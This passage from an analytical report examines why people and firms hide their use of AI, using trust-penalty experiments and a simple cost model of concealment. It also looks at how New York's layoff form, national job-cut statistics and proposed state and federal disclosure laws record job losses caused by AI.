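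The warehouse experiment is a somewhat better test. Participants who saw the disclosure thought the director's methods were less typical and the director himself was less committed to his job and less authentic. The statistics are consistent with people first noticing something unusual and then doubting the person. But the researchers measured these impressions without varying them independently, so the experiment cannot show which caused which. Low commitment is also close to laziness, so the unusualness and laziness explanations overlap. To separate them, an experimenter could tell half the participants that everyone at the warehouse drafts letters with ChatGPT. If trust still fell in that group, laziness would be the better explanation.

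The taboo on replacing people has the least support as a general explanation. It predicts little or no penalty when AI only checks a person's spelling, but Schilke and Reimann found a penalty there. The taboo may still add to the penalty when AI does most of a job, as it might for the graphic designer. An experiment could test this by comparing a designer who admits that AI made the drawings with one who admits that a junior colleague made them. Both designers saved themselves effort, so something else would have to explain any extra loss of trust in the AI user. If that extra loss grew when participants learned that the AI had replaced the junior colleague, they would be objecting to replacement.

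| Explanation | What it predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo on replacing people | Little or no penalty when AI only assists | A penalty even for proofreading |
| Perceived laziness | A penalty even for perfect work, rising with the amount of AI use | Both, in the emoji experiment |
| Doubts about quality | The penalty disappears once people see good results | Most of it did for ethical advice, but people punished perfect emoji counts |
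| Breach of expectations | A smaller penalty where AI use is normal | Some support, mostly from correlations |

### When hiding pays

Someone who uses AI and expects a penalty for saying so has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Let *D* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *L* the trust she loses if someone exposes her, *F* any fine, and *q* the probability of exposure. Concealment pays when

*q* × (*L* + *F*) < *D*.

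Schilke and Reimann's experiments supply values for *D*, the trust lost by disclosing AI use, and show that *L*, the trust lost by being exposed, is larger. This illustration assumes that *L* is one and a half times *D*. On a scale where the user starts with 100 points of trust, the professor loses 16 points by admitting AI use and 24 by being found out, the advertising firm loses 18 or 27, and the designer loses 20 or 30. With no fine, all three do better to hide it unless the probability of exposure is above two-thirds. This break-even probability is *D* divided by *L*, so a harsher public does not make people more honest if it increases both losses in the same proportion.

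The table shows the advertising firm's expected loss from hiding its use of AI, with fines expressed in points of trust. The firm loses 18 points if it discloses.

| Probability of exposure | No fine | Fine worth 9 points | Fine worth 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 (hide) | 3.6 (hide) | 5.4 (hide) |
| 40% | 10.8 (hide) | 14.4 (hide) | 21.6 (disclose) |
| 60% | 16.2 (hide) | 21.6 (disclose) | 32.4 (disclose) |
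| 80% | 21.6 (disclose) | 28.8 (disclose) | 43.2 (disclose) |

A fine worth 9 points of trust lowers the break-even probability of exposure from 67 to 50 per cent, and one worth 27 points lowers it to 33 per cent. But the same fine in dollars matters less to a larger firm. If a small shop values a point of trust at $100, New York's $1,000 fine for a first violation is worth 10 points and lowers the break-even probability to 49 per cent. If a national brand values a point at $10,000, the same fine is worth a tenth of a point and barely changes the probability. When exposure is unlikely, better detection does more than any ordinary fine. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a firm would prefer to disclose only if the fine were worth more than 153 points.

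People who repeatedly hide their AI use may run a greater risk than they realise. If a professor has a 7 per cent chance of being found out each time she grades an assignment with AI, her chance of being found out at least once reaches 69 per cent after 16 assignments. That is just above the break-even point, even though hiding would have looked sensible each time.

The inequality leaves out the option of not using AI at all. Suppose the designer's time savings are worth 15 points of trust to her. If she discloses, she loses 20 points and ends up 5 worse off than if she had done the work by hand. If she hides her use and has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed, her expected loss is 9 points, so she comes out 6 ahead. If better detection raises that chance to 80 per cent, her expected loss rises to 24 points, more than the time savings are worth, and she stops using AI. Strict enforcement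 would make her stop using AI rather than disclose it. The workers in Almog's study did something similar when their reliance on AI became visible, and they became less accurate as a result.

Detectors also sometimes wrongly flag human work, which would impose the exposure penalty on people who never used AI. Niszczota and Grützner's results suggest that not everyone would believe these people's denials. Schilke and Reimann think that the threat of exposure can make a mandatory disclosure policy work if an organisation enforces it strictly, but they warn that weak enforcement puts the burden on people who comply.

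UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes research by Luca Cian and colleagues in which readers trusted news outlets less the more openly the outlets disclosed AI use. It also reports that Business Insider told its journalists they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers. Employers have a similar incentive not to mention AI when they explain layoffs.

The wording of a disclosure affects how tempting it is to hide AI use. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that 40 news readers trusted an article less after reading a detailed account of how AI had contributed to it, but not after reading a one-line notice. Yet *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that focus groups want more than a bare label when AI has done substantial work. If both findings hold up, publishers will lose trust by giving readers the information they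 ask for. A study of 40 readers is too small to settle this, but advertisers who word their own labels have an incentive to keep them short.

### Labelled advertisements and AI music

Experiments on advertisements are less encouraging for the actors' union than the research on individuals. *LLM or Human?* summarises research by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-generated advertisements higher in quality than human-made ones, and disclosing their origin reduced the advantage. Advertisers can accept a smaller advantage, particularly if the advertisement was also cheaper to make. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* cites a study by Koning and Voorveld in which disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects. The 18 per cent fall that Schilke and Reimann found was among investors, who may care less about an advertisement's appeal than about what it suggests about the firm's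 judgment.

*From AI labels to trust* found that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on people's trust in them or willingness to share them. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of disclosure in news, and few of them separated the effect of the label from the effect of knowing who wrote the story.

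Labels could also help people who don't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers suspect that unlabelled books were written by AI. It cites research showing that people trust AI-written material less when they believe it is mixed with human work. Amazon sells both, so readers may suspect any book there, including one that a person spent years writing. If AI work were reliably labelled, readers could infer that an unlabelled book was written by a person.

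Deezer, a French music-streaming service, began labelling AI music in June 2025. It runs its own detector on uploads instead of relying on artists to disclose AI use. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. In August 2025 the figure was almost 30,000, or about a fifth of uploads, according to Michigan Public. Deezer has labelled more than 14 million albums and removed more than 42 million tracks from its recommendations.

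Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening on Deezer, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, inflated to collect royalties. If the same share held in 2026, real listeners to AI music accounted for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. This is weak evidence that audiences shun AI music, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and many of them were never meant for listeners. Labelling a track as AI-generated does not hurt fraudsters, who collect royalties from fake streams and don't need listeners' trust. Withholding royalties does hurt them, and Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty payments.

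Listeners would struggle to avoid AI music without help. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer (2025), participants heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97 per cent failed to identify which were which. They did slightly worse than chance, since about 88 per cent would have made at least one mistake by tossing a coin for each song. Just over half felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell. Eighty per cent wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter it out.

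Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results. The number of people who use it will be better evidence than the survey, in which 45 per cent said they liked the idea. Even then, a listener might use it to avoid spam without objecting to AI itself.

Spotify relies more on artists' own disclosures. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has introduced AI Credits, which let artists say how they used AI in a song, although Spotify itself intends to help determine whether a profile belongs to a real person. Deezer raises the probability of exposure in the inequality, while Spotify's credits leave disclosure mostly to artists, who may lose by being honest. Deezer's research head acknowledged in 2025 that its detector recognised songs only from certain tools and that people could get around it. The company says the detector now covers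 the most widely used generators and has become better at catching music from unfamiliar ones.

### Signs that the penalty is fading

Schilke and Reimann predict in their follow-up that if people punish AI use because it is unusual, they will stop as it becomes common. They reason that routine behaviour does not prompt anyone to ask whether it is proper. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that knowing who uses AI will reveal less about people once everybody does, but does not test this.

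Some evidence suggests that people judge AI use less harshly when they are used to it or their team welcomes it. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports two trust-game experiments played for real money. Players mostly trusted partners who disclosed writing their messages with AI as much as those who had not used it, and the authors suggest that people may have become used to such messages. In the emoji experiment, people who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as a worker relied more on AI. Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use, and these participants thought the AI user was more efficient than a colleague who did not mention AI.

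That last result deserves some caution, because Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces. AI enthusiasts probably tend to join teams that celebrate AI, so they might have judged the colleague kindly wherever they worked. Atlassian concludes that managers should celebrate AI use, but it sells software to them and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

Other evidence suggests that disapproval does not fade with exposure to AI. Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity with AI and frequent use of it did not reduce the penalty. A favourable attitude to technology reduced it but did not eliminate it. This conflicts with the emoji experiment, but that experiment measured bonuses, and someone can leave a worker's bonus intact and still trust her less. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a study by the research firm Luminate in which net interest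 in AI's involvement in music fell from −13 to −20 per cent between May and November 2025. AI music became much more common during those months.

Atlassian's own figures are the hardest to reconcile with the prediction. In its separate survey of 1,006 workers in spring 2026, 94 per cent had used AI at work in the previous month, and nearly 80 per cent were open about it with managers and colleagues. AI use was by then common and mostly open in American offices, but workers in the experiment still marked down a colleague for it. People may be slow to change their ideas of proper conduct, in which case the penalty should shrink over the next few years. Or they may have understood that AI use is normal and thought less of the colleague for not making the small effort of writing a short email. That kind of penalty would last as long as people admire effort, and it would affect anyone whose work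 appeared to take no effort.

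## New York's layoff form and the reasons employers give

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. Employers who answer yes must name the technology. Answering yes is a more damaging admission than the one in the disclosure experiments, where someone admits that AI helped with a piece of work.

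New York required layoff notices before it added a question about AI to the form. Under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in New York must warn the state and their staff before a mass layoff or closure (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). The form is due at least 90 days ahead. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the new question in January 2025, and the state's Department of Labor added it two months later. The legislature did not amend the Act. Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called the change minimal but symbolically significant.

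The Act generally doesn't cover layoffs of fewer than 25 people at a site, so the bereavement line could replace all ten of its counsellors without filing anything. In July 2026 the state nurses' union said that 12 nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had lost their jobs to AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). If the union is right, this is as clear a case of replacement as any in New York so far, but the hospital didn't have to report it on the form.

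### No ticks from 162 employers

In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason (Government Technology, *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the employers, and all three have talked publicly about adopting AI tools. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), a review by lawyers published in May, still found no notices citing AI after the first full year. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated the finding for that year on 3 December, and no later notice citing AI appears to be public knowledge.

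How surprising is a zero? Let *a* be the share of employers whose layoffs automation really contributed to, and *h* the share of those who would say so on the form. If employers act independently, the chance that none of 162 ticks the box is

(1 − *a* × *h*)^162.

If automation contributed to layoffs at one in twenty employers and all of those employers admitted it, the chance that none would report it is about 1 in 4,000. If it contributed at one in a hundred and all of them admitted it, the chance is about 1 in 5. But the chance is also about 1 in 5 if automation contributed at one in twenty and only a fifth of those employers admitted it. Other evidence is therefore needed to tell whether AI has replaced hardly anyone in New York or most employers are hiding it.

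### Why an employer might leave the box empty

Before the form existed, people expected fear of a backlash to keep employers from admitting AI job cuts. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance to admit such cuts as an obstacle in the week Hochul announced the plan. Yet Giella reports that US employers publicly cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026. Fear of public anger can explain the zero only if something about the state form makes employers more afraid to cite AI there than in a press release.

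One reason may be that no company has ticked the box yet. The notices are public and reporters check them, so the first company in New York to tick it would get all the attention that a hundred companies would otherwise share. Each employer can therefore prefer to leave the box empty, even if none of them would mind being the fiftieth to tick it. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the first tick, if it comes, will lead to others.

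Legal caution explains the gap between form and press release more directly. An executive's remark about efficiency commits the company to very little, but a notice is a dated filing about particular people at a particular address. Lawyers disagree about whether New York employers must answer the form's question. Gutstein and Uddin treat it as a requirement, while the review in National Law Review points out that the Act's text never changed, so employers may wonder whether answering is optional. An accurate answer is also hard to give. Maurer (2025), in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, expected from the start that identifying AI-related layoffs would be a challenge. The question is vague, and the state has not named a penalty for leaving it blank or said what it will do with a yes, so a cautious lawyer will advise leaving it blank. By the logic of the concealment inequality,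 with almost no chance of exposure and no fine, any disadvantage to disclosing is enough to keep a company quiet.

The reasons on the notices include economic circumstances, a lost contract, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation, and a company may have two or three of these at once. Because the state asks only whether technology *contributed*, mixed causes should lead more employers to tick the technology box. They would lead fewer to tick it only if employers thought the question was about the sole reason, and the National Law Review piece says employers may be unsure whether it means a contributing reason or the sole one.

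AI may also not yet have replaced these workers, and the timing makes this more plausible. The count of 162 employers covers the year from March 2025, and through November 2025 employers across the country cited AI for only about 5 per cent of the cuts they announced. The large wave of cuts blamed on AI came in the spring of 2026, after the count had closed, so the zero and the national figures for 2026 cover different periods.

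The count is probably zero because software had plainly taken over people's work in few layoffs, and the companies behind those few were legally cautious and had little reason to say so. The form is weak evidence that employers fear moral outrage in particular.

### Twenty-three per cent of announcements, one per cent of workers

The national figures on AI job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed employees find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announced and sorts them by the reason given. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for June found that employers had cited AI for 101,743 of the 443,604 cuts they announced in the first half of the year, or 23 per cent. By the end of November, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the total had reached 692,510 and AI's share had fallen to 21 per cent. The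 share is more uneven when calculated for the periods between reports.

| Period | Cuts announced | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–March 2026 | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April–June 2026 | 226,242 | 74,098 | 33% |
| July–November 2026 | 248,906 | 40,650 | 16% |

The monthly figures vary even more. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports that AI's share of announced job cuts was 7 per cent in January and 40 per cent in May. AI's ability to do office work did not improve nearly that fast. A few large technology companies announced cuts that spring, and how they described those cuts moved the national figure.

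Workers give a very different account. In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the main reason for it in their own words. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that 1 per cent named AI or automation. Four in five of those interviewed had lost their jobs within the past year.

The two figures could both be right because they are shares of different totals. James and Pendell cite official statistics showing 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that rate, about 11.4 million people would have lost their jobs this way in the first half of the year, and the cuts in Challenger's tally come to less than 4 per cent of that total. The 101,743 cuts blamed on AI are then about 0.9 per cent of all layoffs, close to the share workers reported. The match is partly coincidence, since some announced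 cuts will take years to happen and the official figure includes people dismissed for misconduct. Large companies announce their cuts and often mention AI, but most job losses happen elsewhere and are not publicly announced.

Neither figure measures what AI caused. Challenger's count relies on the reasons employers give, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Gallup's relies on what workers know, and James and Pendell warn that people who blamed restructuring or cost-cutting may have lost their jobs partly because of AI without being told. In their data, technology workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it at least monthly. Perhaps employers keep the people who have learned the new tools, or perhaps AI users hold safer jobs. If the first is true, AI affected who was laid off without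 taking over their work, and it is unclear how such an employer should answer New York's question.

### AI washing

Some of the 142,393 cuts probably had little to do with AI. A company that dismisses people because sales have fallen can sound ahead of its rivals, rather than in trouble, by crediting AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, which sells labour market data, told Human Resources Director that some people describe AI as replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data." According to the article, a plan that doesn't specify which work AI will change looks much like ordinary cost-cutting.

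The totals are compatible with employers relabelling ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs. Cuts blamed on AI rose 2.6-fold between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. Much of that fall came from the end of the federal government's mass dismissals of 2025, but announced cuts outside government still fell by roughly a quarter. If AI had added a wave of layoffs to the usual ones, the total should have risen, other things being equal. But employers' hiring plans were up 36 per cent for the year, according to Blumenfeld's report, and a healthier economy could have hidden a real wave.

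Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, has suggested a third possibility besides honest attribution and AI washing. Whether or not AI is taking over the individual jobs, he said of the April figures, "the money for those roles is" going to it (CME Group, 2026). A software company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power can truthfully say that AI led to the cuts, even though no AI system does any of their former work. Observers who object to putting a price on human work should find this at least as offensive as replacement, since the company has spent its employees' wages on machines and their work may go undone.

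Direct evidence of managers admitting to AI washing is scarce, and surveys by firms with something to sell are a poor substitute. In an Orgvue survey, 39 per cent of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, whereas 162 New York employers reported no such redundancies. The leaders may have exaggerated, since saying yes to a software vendor had no consequences and may have sounded modern. It is also possible, quite possibly at the same time, that the New York employers concealed AI's role because they were reporting to a government department.

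There is little evidence for the common claim that managers have a motive to blame layoffs on AI because investors reward it. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the example of the shoe maker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600 per cent after it announced a move into AI. But Allbirds was announcing a new line of business, so the rise doesn't show how investors respond to layoffs attributed to AI. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest the opposite of the claim, since investors in them trusted a firm less when its advertisements disclosed AI use. A proper test would compare share prices after layoffs that companies attributed to AI with those after layoffs of similar size that companies attributed to weak demand.

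### One layoff, several audiences

In early 2024, United Parcel Service carried out the largest layoffs in its history. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make them possible. For example, salespeople could now put together proposals without asking pricing experts for guidance. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had drawn no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs. Fortune (2024) called this an "AI two-step", in which companies show investors that AI does more with less but avoid the alarm caused by linking it to job losses.

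The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. If salespeople stop calling the pricing experts, the company needs fewer of them, even though no machine has directly taken over an expert's job. One could call that replacement or not. Tomé's audience was interested in the savings and the spokesperson's in the workers, and each audience heard the description that suited it.

| Audience | What a company gains by crediting AI | What it risks |
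|---|---|---|
| Investors | It looks efficient, not short of customers | Awkward questions if the savings never appear |
| Customers | Very little | Doubts about quality, anger on the workers' behalf |
| Remaining staff | Very little | Resignations, and reluctance to help improve the software |
| The state | Nothing | A public record, and perhaps new duties |

A company that tailors its message to each audience will promote AI on an earnings call and leave it out of New York's layoff form. This doesn't take a coordinated plan, because the investor relations team drafts the call and an employment lawyer fills in the form. But the company can't keep its audiences separate for long. Duolingo's memo began as an email to staff, and its users were soon complaining about it on TikTok.

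Companies outside the technology industry have also become willing to attribute layoffs to AI. Andy Challenger said of the November figures that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most his firm has ever recorded for them. Describing cuts as part of a long-term plan sounds gentler than describing them as a way to save money. It also resembles the wording one would choose based on research on taboo trade-offs, since it mentions neither the money nor the people.

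### What a box without a definition can record

New York never defined what counts as automation, how much it must contribute to a layoff, or over what period. Roberta Reardon, the state's labor commissioner, acknowledged a problem of definition as soon as Hochul made the proposal, according to National Law Review's *New York Proposal to Protect Workers Displaced by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Littler, an employment law firm, noted at the time that the governor had not explained how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it.

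Suppose a company dismisses 100 people: 30 because software now does their work, 50 to free money for AI projects, and 20 because sales fell. The company says in its press release that it is "reorganising around AI."

| Who is counting | What they count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's form | Whether technology contributed | One tick, or none |
| Challenger | The reason the company announced | 100 |
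| Gallup | The main reason each worker gives | Anything from 0 to 80, depending on what the workers know |
| A strict count of replacement | People whose tasks software now does | 30 |

An employer could honestly do any of the four. The state would learn less from a tick than from any of the other answers, because a tick would apply to the whole notice and wouldn't show whether 3, 30 or 100 workers had been replaced. Even the ordinary reasons on the notices can be uninformative. In November 2026 the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges gave notice of a closure affecting 731 workers at its Fifth Avenue office. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) reproduces the state's listing, which gives the reason as "Other". The closure may have nothing to do with AI, but a reader cannot tell from the listing.

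The order of the questions makes things worse, because only employers who say yes face a further question, which asks them to name the technology. A better form would ask every employer factual questions: which tasks did these people do, who or what will do them after they leave, and what has the company told its investors about AI in the past year? Officials could check the answers against job advertisements, software contracts and earnings calls, but those sources don't help them decide whether a technology "contributed" to a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

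### What other state laws would change

California has put the duty to disclose in the law itself, which removes one excuse that New York employers have. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Employers will have to say when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the existing thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, and causing a layoff is a higher bar than contributing to it. A company that would rather not disclose AI's role may therefore prefer California's wording. Connecticut's new AI law, in force since October, also requires employers to address the connection between AI and job cuts in their notices.

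New York's legislature tried again in June 2026, when both houses passed the AI Labor Information Act, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would replace a one-time disclosure with an annual report from publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to report how many workers AI displaced, how many hours it cut, how many positions they left unfilled because of it, and how many jobs it created. The Department of Labor would publish the results by industry, region and business size. On 27 August, the bill's sponsors and several unions were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Because the published totals would not identify individual companies, the public would have no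 particular employer to be angry with. That should make employers more candid, but it should also make the public less able to act on what they disclose.

Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would instead impose obligations on employers that replace workers with automation. It would cover employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state. It defines "technological displacement" more precisely than the other proposals do, as cuts to jobs or hours equal to a quarter of total workforce time within twelve months, with AI or other automation as a substantial cause. The employer would have to describe the tasks it is automating and name the vendor. For 90 days it would have to keep the workers on, pay them the equivalent or put them in a retraining programme. Wilful violators would face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, as well as back pay and the loss of state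 grants.

These duties also give employers a reason to conceal displacement. Suppose a company with 150 employees replaces 40 of them, each earning $80,000. Admitting the displacement and paying their wages for 90 days would cost about $789,000. If the company conceals it and the state finds out after 90 days, it could owe $900,000 in penalties plus the same wages in back pay, or $1.69 million. Concealment therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of being caught is below about 47 per cent. Employers can also avoid the duty by staying just under the definition's threshold. One that automates 24 per cent of workforce time in one year and 24 per cent in the next never triggers it.

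### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 5 November 2025 that would replace announcements and guesses with regular counts of jobs lost. Warner argued that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

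Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), or S. 3108, every publicly traded company and federal agency would report to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Secretary would decide by regulation, within 180 days of enactment, which large private companies must report too. Each report would give four numbers for the United States:

- people laid off, where this was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their functions
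- people hired substantially because the company adopted AI
- posts occupied in the previous quarter that the company has decided not to refill, for the same reason as the layoffs
- people whom it is retraining because of AI

The Labor Department would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. Every six months it would also estimate AI's net effect on jobs.

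The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, and Giella's article of December 2026 still lists it among introduced bills. A House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), followed on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. A milder Senate bill from April, which Congress Docket's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) tracks, would make disclosure voluntary. New York's form has been voluntary in practice, so its results give a fair idea of what to expect from voluntary disclosure.

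S. 3108 would improve on the form. A company that replaced 30 of 100 laid-off workers with AI could report 30, without having to choose between denying any replacement and seeming to attribute all 100 layoffs to AI. Every listed company would file every quarter, even without layoffs, so no company would have to be the first to report. The count of unfilled posts is perhaps the most valuable part, because layoff notices would not record a company that shrinks as Klarna did, by leaving posts empty. Once the figures are public, a company that tells investors AI has transformed its costs but reports no affected jobs would have to explain the difference to its shareholders' lawyers.

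Compliance may depend mostly on that last pressure, because the bill contains no penalty and no provision for audits. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but "substantially due" leaves so much to judgment that a prosecutor would rarely be able to prove a lie. The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from an existing statute but does not define "substantially due", which is the phrase employers will argue about. The 50 people dismissed to pay for AI projects would not count, since AI did not take over their functions. The same company would have good reason to count generously the people it has hired or is retraining because of AI, which would make the net effect look better in the six-monthly estimate.

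The bill doesn't settle whether the published data will name companies, and that may affect how truthfully they answer. It requires confidential procedures for private companies but not for listed ones, so the data might identify listed companies by name. If it does, customers and unions could act on the figures, and companies would have the same motives to hide the truth as they have in New York. If it doesn't, companies would have less to fear and the statistics would probably be better, but nobody could hold a particular employer to its answer. The sponsors want both a clear national picture and AI that "works for the people", in Hawley's phrase, and confidentiality serves the first goal much better than the second.

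Companies could still conceal some replacement by citing "restructuring", and a company that hires no one for work it would once have staffed has no previously occupied post to report. Outsourcing is a wider gap, because the bill counts only people whom the company itself lays off. The 700 contractors whose work Klarna's assistant took over would probably not appear in any company's figures, even if they had worked in Ohio. Duolingo's quarterly total would also have left out any contractors it stopped using for work that AI can do.
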